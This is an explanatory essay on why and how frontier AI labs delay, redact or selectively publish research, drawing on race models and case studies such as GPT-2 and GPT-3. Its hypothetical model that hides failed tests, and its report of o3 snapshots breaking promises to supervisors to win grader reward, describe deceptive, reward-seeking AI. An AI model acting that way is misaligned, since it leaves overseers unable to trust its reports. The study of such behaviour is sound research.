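# How frontier AI labs delay, redact and select what they publish to avoid helping rivals catch up

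## Leaders, followers and three ways of holding research back

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable in the world. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their researchers study how to make models more capable and how to keep them safe, and for years they published much of both kinds of work. The labs now hold more of it back, partly because a paper that explains how to build a system also helps rivals build one. They delay papers, remove details, or publish only some kinds of findings.

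To see how these approaches differ, suppose a lab trains a model with a new method that has it practise on software projects lasting several days. The model becomes much better at long projects, but late in training it also starts to hide failed tests from the person who set the task. The researchers develop a check that catches most of the hiding, then draft a paper describing the method, the finding and the check.

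*Delay* means holding the finished paper back for a set time or until a set event, such as a rival's release of a comparable model. A fixed delay is also called an embargo. If the lab waits nine months, the whole paper eventually becomes public, but another lab training in the same way works for those nine months without knowing about the hiding or the check.

*Redaction* means publishing the document with specific details removed. The lab could post the draft tomorrow without the pages on the training method. Outsiders would learn that a model can pick up this habit during training, but they would struggle to tell whether their own training carries the same risk, and they could not rerun the experiment.

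*Selective publication* means publishing some kinds of finding, such as safety results, and keeping other kinds private. Here the lab would write a separate paper about the hiding, perhaps demonstrating it on an older model, and never write up the method. Outsiders can see that a redacted paper leaves something out, but with selective publication they may not know that the method exists.

A published study comes fairly close to the invented one. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to seek high scores from the automated grader used in training, even against their developers' wishes. They took snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capability and included no safety training, and trained copies of each on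 made-up documents with opposite claims about what the grader rewards. A late snapshot broke an explicit promise to a supervisor 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%, so the sensitivity to the grader had grown during training. Other researchers can follow how the team measured this, but to repeat the o3 result they would need snapshots that only OpenAI has. The team also applied the technique to gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, so outsiders can check that part much more easily.

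### Leader, follower and lead

A leader is a lab that has a capability or method first, and a follower is a lab trying to reach it. Both terms apply to a particular capability or method, so the same lab can lead in writing software and follow in generating video. The *lead* is the time a follower would need to reach what the leader has now.

*Follower uplift* is the progress a follower makes because of a publication, beyond what it would have made without it. Suppose a follower would need twelve months to match the long-project model by its own research, but only five with the full paper. The uplift is then seven months of progress, and the lead shrinks by the same amount. If the follower was already a few weeks from finding the method itself, a case of *independent discovery*, the same paper would give it almost no uplift, however detailed the pages on training were. Uplift is hard to measure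 because once the paper is out, nobody can observe what the follower would have done without it.

### What a recipe contains

A follower wants the *recipe*, meaning the details needed to reproduce a capability: architecture, data, training method, settings and code.

A modern AI model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Its architecture is the plan for how its parts connect. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text and other data. In *pretraining*, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in this text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands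 of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but few of the behaviours of a useful assistant.

*Post-training* then shapes the base model. Developers may train it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning). They also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences between answers, or from an automatic test of whether a program runs or a sum is right. Developers usually alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

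The recipe includes choices made at every stage, such as how large the network should be, which data to keep and in what proportions, how fast to adjust the weights, which tasks the model practises on and how to grade them. Some of these choices can be described in a sentence, while others take a whole code repository. A company can also mention a method and explain almost nothing about it. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* says that part of the training used "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that make use of more reasoning and theorem-proving data. This gives followers a hint about where to look, but they have to work out the techniques themselves.

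According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while a model is answering, and less from size alone. Commercially sensitive details have therefore probably been shifting towards these methods. Post-training is also the subject of findings like those of Højmark and colleagues on how reinforcement learning affects a model's behaviour.

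### Withholding research and withholding a model

Companies decide separately whether to keep a recipe private and whether to keep a model private. With an *open-weight* release, anyone can download the weights, run the model and alter it. With a closed model, the weights stay on the company's computers and users send requests through a website or a programming interface. A company can also keep a model solely for its own use.

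A follower that gets a model's weights has a working system but no account of how to make the next one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents an annual index that scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their practices. Developers who release weights tend to score better than those who don't, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, are "quite opaque". A lab can also do the opposite and describe a method in a paper without ever releasing the model.

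Followers can also learn from a model without having its weights, through *distillation*, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by leading systems. Distillation alone cannot push past the frontier, because it depends on a stronger model, but it can close part of the gap. A lab that guards its papers may therefore still help rivals through its product.

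Some labs' staff now argue about whether to release certain models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who worried that AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. In the same week, OpenAI became slightly more open about its research. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal figures on how well successive base models predict text, according to *模型太强而不敢发布* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai (第一财经). A follower can use such figures to estimate how far behind it is, but not to learn how to build the models.

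### From open papers to closed reports

The standard example of open publication is the paper behind nearly all of today's language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), written mostly by researchers at Google, introduced the transformer, an architecture in which each position in a text can draw directly on every other. It gave the number of layers (six in each half of the network), the training data (about 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs for one task), the formula for the learning rate, and the hardware and training time (one machine with eight graphics chips, running for twelve hours for the smaller version and three and a half days for the larger). Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*, writes that the paper's wide circulation "supercharged" the development of large language models,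 including OpenAI's.

Many university groups could have afforded to repeat that experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A complete recipe for one would therefore be most useful to a few rich organisations, most of them competitors.

In its 2018 charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI listed publishing most of its AI research among the public goods it provided at the time, but wrote that "we expect that safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". It expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. OpenAI was therefore planning to publish selectively several years before this became common practice. The charter did not mention protecting a commercial lead as a reason.

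The company quoted that passage in February 2019, when it introduced GPT-2, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that people might use the model to produce fake news, spam or abuse on a large scale. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the work anyway, but hoped to limit how many organisations could do so at first and to allow time for discussion.

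Over the following months this turned into a *staged release*, in which a developer puts out larger and larger versions of a model and studies the effects between releases. The first version had 124 million weights, about 8% of the full size. One with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model about nine months after the first announcement. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) describes the intervals as time for analysing risks and benefits. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI adopted the staged plan only in May, as a revision of its earlier position.

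By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model of the same kind more than five times as large. This suggests that once the method was public, withholding code and weights delayed others by months at most, though it doesn't show that these groups would have found the approach without OpenAI's paper. None of them had released a full-size model by then, however, and some had deliberately copied OpenAI's caution. When OpenAI released the last version, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), the company's chief executive, called the original worry misplaced but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing successive systems and learning from how people use them.

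GPT-2's developers had held back a model but explained the research. The bigger change came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and the commercial race sped up. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out nearly everything about how the model was built, citing competition as well as safety. Google shared little about how its Gemini models worked, and some leading firms asked employees to stop publishing papers altogether, Albergotti reported. When he asked the head of one major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy.

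### Why labs publish and why they hold back

Labs gain a good deal from publishing. Researchers want credit for their work, and for about a decade technology companies recruited academics with higher pay and the promise that they could keep publishing. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues of how AI and other risky fields handle sensitive findings, adds that papers attract investment. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes and reproduce results. A safety finding is worth more when other labs can act on it, since an accident at one of them could harm people everywhere.

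Despite these benefits, most young AI companies publish few papers. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), written for China Science Daily, summarises a study by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and his team of 317 privately held AI companies worth more than $1 billion. More than half had never taken the leading role in a paper. OpenAI was by far the most cited, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now put much of their work, so it understates how much they publish.

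The most obvious reason to hold research back is commercial advantage. Drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, as the AI researcher Nur Ahmed points out in the same article, whereas AI companies often gain little from disclosure. Google patented parts of the transformer, but according to the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla, nobody paid Google for it. Companies also fear that outside evaluations will expose trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what independent evaluators may publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

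Labs also withhold research to prevent misuse, the reason OpenAI gave for GPT-2. A less obvious argument concerns racing. Wasil and colleagues imagine twenty major labs, all within three months of catching the leader. Each would feel pressure to cut safety work to keep up, and open papers would help the least careful lab as much as the most careful. If leaders shared less, their lead would be longer and they could use some of that time for safety work. The argument depends on the leaders being fairly responsible, as its proponents acknowledge; if they are not, secrecy concentrates power among irresponsible labs. Wasil and colleagues also note that a lab that is unsure has reason to wait, because it can publish a withheld paper later but can't take back a published one.

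Labs often have both commercial and safety reasons to withhold the same research, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which reason led to a decision. Anthropic's withholding of capabilities research, for example, has been explained in both ways, and both explanations may well be true. In a 2023 post cited by Wasil and colleagues, the company said it rarely published such research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. A year later Albergotti reported that Anthropic was still committed to publishing all its safety research but held back capabilities findings "for competitive purposes".

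Whatever the motive, the case for withholding research depends on whether it slows followers, who can also make their own discoveries and learn from the outputs of released models. It also depends on whether other people can still check a safety finding and use it in time when a lab delays it or publishes it without the method behind it.

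## Deciding whether to withhold: what a lead is meant to buy

A lab that withholds a paper for safety reasons relies on four premises:

1. Publication would speed followers up materially.
2. The world is worse off if followers arrive sooner.
3. The leader will spend its lead on safety.
4. The lab can keep the safety benefits of publishing.

The argument needs all four premises. If the paper would barely help followers, withholding it gains little time, and if the leader spends the extra time on its next product, the delay doesn't improve safety. The first and fourth premises are empirical, and whether they hold varies from paper to paper. The second and third depend more on what leaders and followers want and what they expect of each other. People who agree that advanced AI is dangerous still disagree about both.

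### Why an earlier arrival might be worse

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the world should want AI developers to be more open. He mostly used "openness" to mean releasing code as soon as practicable and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. But he noted that a lab can also be open, to differing degrees, about its data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals.

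In the short term, he expected greater openness to do a little good, because more people could use existing techniques. Once there was time for new research, he found the effect on progress harder to predict. Researchers at different firms would duplicate less work, but firms that could not profit from their ideas might invest less in developing them. He thought progress would plausibly speed up if just one lab became more open, because the other firms would keep their incentive to invest.

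His main worry was about the period around the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If a safety method delays a lab by three months, a lab that is six months ahead can use it and still finish first, but a lab that is one month ahead can't. Openness about code, science and possibly capability could narrow the gap until no lab can finish first while using a safety method that slows it down or reduces performance. This could happen even if the closest rival isn't reckless.

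Bostrom favoured openness about safety measures and goals, and wanted outsiders to be able to contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. He also thought openness may make it less likely that a small group monopolises AI, a benefit that withholding gives up. When he was writing, Google, Facebook and Microsoft regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and he thought more openness would have little short-term effect because so much was already public. That estimate probably doesn't apply to labs that now keep most of their training methods private.

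The case for protecting a lead is stronger if the follower is less careful than the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a scenario in which the follower starts six months behind and its safety knowledge grows at half the leader's rate. Once the follower's capability passes a threshold, it becomes a separate source of catastrophic risk. If it reaches that threshold sooner, it has had less time to learn how to avoid a catastrophe. But the scenario assumes this difference in safety, and a lab deciding whether to publish would have to find out whether it is true of its own rivals. If the closest follower is more careful than the leader, helping it catch up could make the world safer.

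A longer lead may also make followers less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they could develop safely or unsafely. Players who had fallen behind were drawn to unsafe choices because these offered a chance to recover. The finding comes from exploratory analyses of a game, and unlike the players, a lab has lawyers, customers and staff to restrain it. Still, the leader can't assume that a follower will stay just as careful as the gap grows.

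### Burning the lead

In *Against SURA*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) describes how leading AI companies could use their lead to work on alignment, which means trying to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. He would prefer a global pause on AI development, hopefully lasting decades, which he calls Plan A. If the world fails to agree on one, Plan C is for the leading companies that take alignment seriously to pause together for the length of their lead over the nearest company that doesn't. That lead might be six months held by one company, or two months shared by two. They would "burn the lead" by spending it on alignment research, then release a superintelligence they hope is aligned, just before the other company catches up.

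Alexander wants labs to wait until the end to pause because they could then do the research with AI systems on the brink of superintelligence. If they spent a month on it today, they would have to use weaker systems, which may not have the same faults and can't help as much. This gives a lab a reason to guard its recipes well before it intends to pause, since any time a follower gains from a paper leaves the lab less time for research in those final weeks.

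The essay's title refers to "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the position that companies and their employees should stop building advanced AI even if no one else does. Alexander rejects it because he worries that its supporters are giving up the fallback while doing little or nothing to make a global pause more likely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, disputes much of this in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). But he accepts what he calls Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes would have to come through something like Plan C.

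Plan C only works if the lab has a lead it can use up. The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic is in practice following a version of it, in which it races to the most capable AI it believes it can control, pauses for alignment research, and then finishes development. CA23 estimates that Anthropic will have less than a month for the pause. This is one person's forecast, and leads can change quickly, but a lab that found a fault in its base model might not have time to pretrain a new one in a month. Each paper also matters more when the lead is short. A paper that helped rivals catch up by two weeks would remove half of a four-week lead, but less than a tenth of a six-month one.

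In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) would instead have a lab stop capability research now, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if nobody followed its example. The lab would use some of its lead working on weaker models, but it would also test, while there is still time to react, whether rivals are willing to slow down. Irving also doubts that getting a company to promise a conditional pause is easier than getting it to pause. To keep such a promise, managers would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what rivals will do, and companies tend not to. Plan C has the same problem, because someone has to decide that the last safe moment has come.

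### Whether the leader will stop

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how a company can keep postponing that decision. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led an internal research infrastructure team, and left about three months before writing the letter. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see it as desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Over that period, it also removed a commitment to pause its capabilities work unilaterally under certain conditions.

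Zarkesh attributes this to altruism rather than cynicism. If you believe your company is more likely than its competitors to do good, keeping it ahead can seem to justify almost any compromise. The belief also gives staff a reason to think badly of rivals, because the case for racing them weakens if they seem trustworthy. A lab could therefore overrate the second premise, since its staff have a motive to believe that followers are careless.

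There is also evidence on the other side. In the same letter, Zarkesh credits Anthropic with delaying its next frontier pretraining run, moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety, and letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that it sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and sometimes doesn't. The record therefore shows that a leading lab can give up part of its lead for safety, but not that it would do so when Plan C requires it, when the model would be the most valuable thing anyone had ever built.

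Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the plan even if the leader keeps its word. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) he argues that it is equivalent to openly nationalistic calls to win the race, because in both a group decides it is the good side and accelerates to have more time before the bad side becomes dangerous. He calls this "small-coalition" thinking and contrasts it with a rule he learned from Alexander's earlier essays, which is to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Racing ahead fails this test because any lab, careful or not, can adopt the same plan and believe in it just as sincerely. Withholding papers has the same weakness, because if every lab that thinks itself the most responsible keeps its methods private, outsiders can't use secrecy to identify the responsible ones.

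Alexander replies, in a passage Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, that he too prefers bargaining. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that the companies may fail to arrange it. This answers part of the objection, since he isn't recommending a race instead of an agreement. But the companies still widen their lead in the meantime, and their rivals have to judge them by that.

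### When knowing a rival's progress adds danger

Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of such races, which help with the third premise because they define exactly what a leader wants and knows. The best-known model, from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), assumes that several teams are trying to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (certain disaster if it wins) to 1 (no risk). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. Each team chooses only once and cannot respond to the others' choices.

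A team that wins without a disaster gets a payoff of 1. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds losing to that rival. A disaster gives everyone 0.

When the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The second team will therefore undercut the leader whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without being undercut. With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 allows a level of 0.8, which lowers the chance to 20%.

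This supports the idea that a lead can improve safety, but only because the model leaves out most of the reasons to doubt it. In the model, the leader has no investors and there is no next product, so it gains nothing from being further ahead than it needs to be and uses all its spare lead for safety.

More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that danger increases as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and about their own. For example, suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and each is equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1. If neither knows even its own capability, each does best to choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is one in two. If both know everything, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, which averages 1/3, so the chance of disaster rises to two in three.

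A team that doesn't know how its capability compares with its rivals' gains little by cutting safety slightly, because the difference in capability will probably decide the race anyway. A team that knows a rival is just behind has to cut safety or lose. A team that knows it has a big lead can keep its safety high, but in this example that doesn't offset the safety lost in close races.

The safest teams in the model don't know their own strength, but a lab that withholds its papers still knows how good its models are, so this result is not a general case for secrecy. If each team in the example knows its own capability but not its rival's, the chance of disaster is two in three, the same as when everything is public, so hiding progress from rivals does not reduce the risk in this case. *AI race*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, adds that teams that hear ignorance is safer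 might adopt a culture of secrecy, which could make it harder for rivals to trust each other.

### When hidden progress undermines an agreement

Trust matters more if labs are trying to slow down together. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing capability development so that safety research and institutions can catch up, and the heads of several other American AI firms soon voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when firms that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily.

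In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Above that level, there is a constant risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk doesn't fall as the gap grows. Until a disaster happens, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β.

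The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", which measures how dangerous it is to race from the point where capability and safety are level. If it is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a permanent slowdown. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, a slowdown is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it, but endless racing is not. Between these thresholds, both equilibria are possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

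Fudenberg and Koh give an example in the middle range, with *g* = 1/2, α = 2, β = 1 and a hazard of 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. If the rival races throughout, the leader earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit flow by racing from the start, and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing again. The gap is only about 1.5%, but a firm that maximises profit would refuse to slow down. It does better by slowing if it expects the rival to join the slowdown once they are level. When capability is already far above safety, a selfish leader races forever, even though this is when safety most needs time to catch up.

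They then add a lag, *L*, between developing a model internally and deploying it, and assume that rivals can't see the model until it is deployed. A firm that breaks the slowdown can now race unseen for that long. By the time its rival notices, it has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which remains even if the rival races in response. With *g* = 1/2 and a lag of six months, that lead equals three months of full-speed development. In the middle range of hazard, provided the risk never climbs above the upper cutoff, a slowdown holds only if the lag is shorter than some limit. At low hazard no lag is short enough, and at high hazard a slowdown can hold however long the lag.

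They propose letting outsiders see internal progress, for example by having evaluators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, work inside the labs. Their model may understate the need for this, because it treats internal AI systems as harmless until deployment. A system that helps design its successor could be dangerous before any customer uses it.

### What would reconcile the models

Information about a rival makes the outcome worse in the earlier model but helps sustain restraint in the later one, mainly because the models differ in what firms can do with that information. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single choice and a prize for finishing first, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut safety. Fudenberg and Koh assume continuing competition, in which a firm can see that its rival has stopped cooperating and respond. A model with both a final prize and a chance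 to respond could probably give either result. Openness would help sustain restraint if firms could detect cheating well before anyone could win. It would help much less if one firm could get from a visible burst of progress to the prize before the others could react.

The decision also depends on how much a small lead is worth. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* compares unknown, private and public capabilities in a race where a disaster harms everyone. It also varies how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. In a less decisive race, a close rival gives the leader less reason to cut safety. Labs probably can't tell yet how decisive their own race is.

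Neither model deals directly with papers, which can reveal both a recipe and how capable a lab's internal systems are. A recipe helps a follower catch up, which shrinks Δ in the first model. Information about capabilities mainly changes what rivals know about the race. A lab can disclose capabilities and withhold the recipe, as OpenAI did with its figures on successive base models. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield recommend something similar in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that developers need some openness to build trust but rarely need full openness, and suggest explaining publication decisions and letting outsiders visit the lab. A good evaluation score can still hint that a line of research works, so a lab can't completely separate the two kinds of information.

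### A cheaper way to train, two months ahead

Suppose a lab with a two-month lead finds a method that cuts the computation needed to train a given model by 30% but doesn't improve safety. The lab has to decide whether to publish it.

A follower whose next training run would take ten weeks could finish it in seven with the method. Assuming that copying the method takes a week, the follower gains two weeks, and the lead falls from about nine weeks to seven. If the follower has already found a similar saving, it gains almost nothing, and there is no case for withholding the method.

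Whether those two weeks do any harm depends on which rival gains them and what it is building. If the next generation of models is no more dangerous than the current one, an earlier arrival may mean only cheaper products. An earlier arrival is worse if the next generation could cause a catastrophe and the follower tests its models poorly. Publishing a cheaper method may also let in companies that couldn't previously afford to compete. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams can increase the danger, so the lab should consider these newcomers as well as its nearest rival.

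Suppose the lab withholds the method. Its next run also takes seven weeks, so it could begin the following one three weeks early. If it does, the frontier moves faster, safety research has less time to keep up, and the lab can hardly call its secrecy a safety measure. If it keeps to its original schedule and uses the spare three weeks of computing for alignment work, the third premise holds, at least for this method. The lab could make that plan more believable by telling outside evaluators in advance how much computing it will set aside and what would make it change the plan.

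The fourth premise is the easiest to meet here, since the paper contains no safety finding for others to miss. University researchers with small budgets would lose a cheaper way to train models for their experiments, a real but probably modest loss. The lab can still announce that its training costs have fallen by 30% without explaining how. If it has joined a slowdown, it should at least tell the evaluators, because rivals who judge its speed by how many chips it owns would otherwise underestimate it.

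## Estimating how much a paper would help a follower

The lab in the last example expected its cheaper training method to save a follower two weeks. A real lab has to estimate this itself, usually without knowing what its rivals have already tried. Labs do make this kind of judgement. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the cuts were aimed at confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

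There is no standard way to measure how much a paper would speed up a follower. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the research organisation RAND to protecting training methods and similar know-how, describes what makes a method valuable to a rival but does not quantify the damage from losing any particular one. A reviewer can still make a rough estimate by splitting a paper into parts and asking the same questions about each.

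### What the paper discloses, and to whom

A paper can disclose that something works, the idea behind it, the settings, the code, the data and the weights. For the long-project model described earlier, these would be the news that a model can handle projects lasting several days, the idea of training it on such projects, the learning rate and other numbers chosen for the run, the training software, the projects themselves, and the finished model. For each item, the reviewer asks three questions about every follower that matters:

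1. Does this follower lack it?
2. Does it have the computing power and staff to use it?
3. How soon would it get it anyway?

Followers often know more than outsiders think. In 2022 DeepMind published the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which tell a developer how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more training data. According to Buck Shlegeris's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew these laws. The paper therefore gave those two labs little they could use, though it may have helped many others.

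A follower's resources matter because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a training method is valuable only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to use it. A company that lacks these could still pass the method on to one that has them, so a reviewer can't ignore poorly resourced followers completely.

A follower might get the method without the paper by discovering it, hiring someone who knows it, or studying the leader's product. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that non-disclosure agreements can limit the spread of specific information but don't stop researchers from taking their methods and general expertise to a new employer. It cites a survey in which a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the previous year. Some methods can also be inferred from using the product. Anyone who used the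 first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, could tell roughly what was new about them, but a subtle training trick may be undetectable from a model's behaviour. If a product will reveal an idea at launch, a paper published the same week gives followers only the details.

### Estimates from the copies of GPT-3

Ben Cottier tried to answer these questions for real models in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies he researched mostly in 2022. They cover GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, and eight similar models. Seven of the nine, including GPT-3, met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which required a similar design and at least 10²³ calculations in training. The other two were clearly weaker but interested him for other reasons. He spent about 500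 hours on the project, using public documents and consulting about 30 experts. He gave most of his figures with a 90% interval, the range he thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value.

Two groups had set out to copy GPT-3. EleutherAI, an independent collective whose members mostly worked part-time, produced a smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B. Meta produced OPT-175B, which was the same size as GPT-3. The table gives Cottier's estimates for each kind of disclosure, with intervals in brackets.

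| What becomes public | What it spares a follower | Cottier's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| That it works | Deciding whether to try | DeepMind and Google scaled up language models about 6 months sooner (1–18 months) |
| The idea | Finding a better approach | The Chinchilla scaling laws cut the computation needed for a GPT-3 equivalent roughly threefold |
| Settings | Trial runs | 8% of the computing cost of a copy (1–20%), or about $440,000 ($68,000–$1.6 million) |
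| Code | Writing and debugging software | Would have saved EleutherAI 2 months (1–6 months) and Meta 2 weeks (1–6 weeks) |
| Data | Collecting and cleaning text | Would have saved EleutherAI 4 weeks (1–10 weeks) |
| Weights | Training a model at all | Progress on practical tasks came half a month sooner (0–2 months), with little effect on the development of more advanced models |

The figure for settings shows how much these numbers depend on judgement. A researcher at an industry lab told Cottier that finding good settings takes perhaps 10% of a project's computing, while Cottier's own first guess was 35%. He gave the researcher's view three times the weight of his own, for a weighted average of about 16%. He then halved this, because a group without GPT-3's settings could have started from those of similar models. EleutherAI relied on GPT-3's settings because it lacked the resources to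 search for its own. Cottier put the time saved at two weeks in one part of the work and a month in another.

These estimates come from one analyst, Cottier, who drew them from a few models in one narrow field and warns that many of his conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. They also cover a period when models were much cheaper to develop. He put the total computing cost of Meta's copy at about $6 million. If good settings still save 8%, a follower spending $500 million would save $40 million, but nobody has shown that the percentage still holds.

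Cottier thought the groups trying to build such models were held back most by a lack of computing power, then by a lack of people with the right experience, and less by missing information. He estimated that an organisation with about $10 million for computing could replicate GPT-3 with around four people who together had two years' experience of training large models. With only $2 million, it couldn't have afforded failed runs, so it would have needed talent and hardware that just three to seven labs had. Published settings and code probably help such a group most, because they help it avoid expensive mistakes.

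### Proof that something works

DeepMind and Google, by contrast, already had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier concluded that they hadn't built one mainly because they didn't know how useful it would be, or how predictably language models improve with scale. They built their own after learning this from GPT-3.

Strong followers often gain most from learning that an approach works, because they have more possible projects than they can fund. Suppose a large lab thinks an approach has a one-in-ten chance of working and a proper test costs $50 million. It would spend about $500 million on such bets for each success. If a rival then shows that the approach works, the lab can expect to succeed for closer to the cost of one test, and its own researchers can work out most of the details. EleutherAI, by contrast, had decided to copy GPT-3 before it started, so it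 gained more from settings than from further proof that the model was good, and would have gained more from code too.

If this is right, a lab that redacts the training method from a paper but leaves in the impressive results may still give its closest rivals the part they most need. But a lab that sells the model can't hide the results for long, even if it leaves them out of the paper.

The evidence from GPT-3 is weaker than the six-month estimate suggests. Cottier couldn't separate the effect of the paper from that of the rumours before it or the excitement after it. Geoffrey Irving, then at DeepMind, told him that colleagues there had already begun to scale up language models for safety research, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier also tried to estimate when experts would otherwise have expected a model trained with as much computation as GPT-3. The average trend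 in training computation gave a date 25 months later, a version of the trend that allowed for unusually large projects gave two months, and a researcher's offhand remark suggested a year. His weighted average was 11 months, with an interval from 5 to 17, but the two trend calculations used the same data and differed by almost two years.

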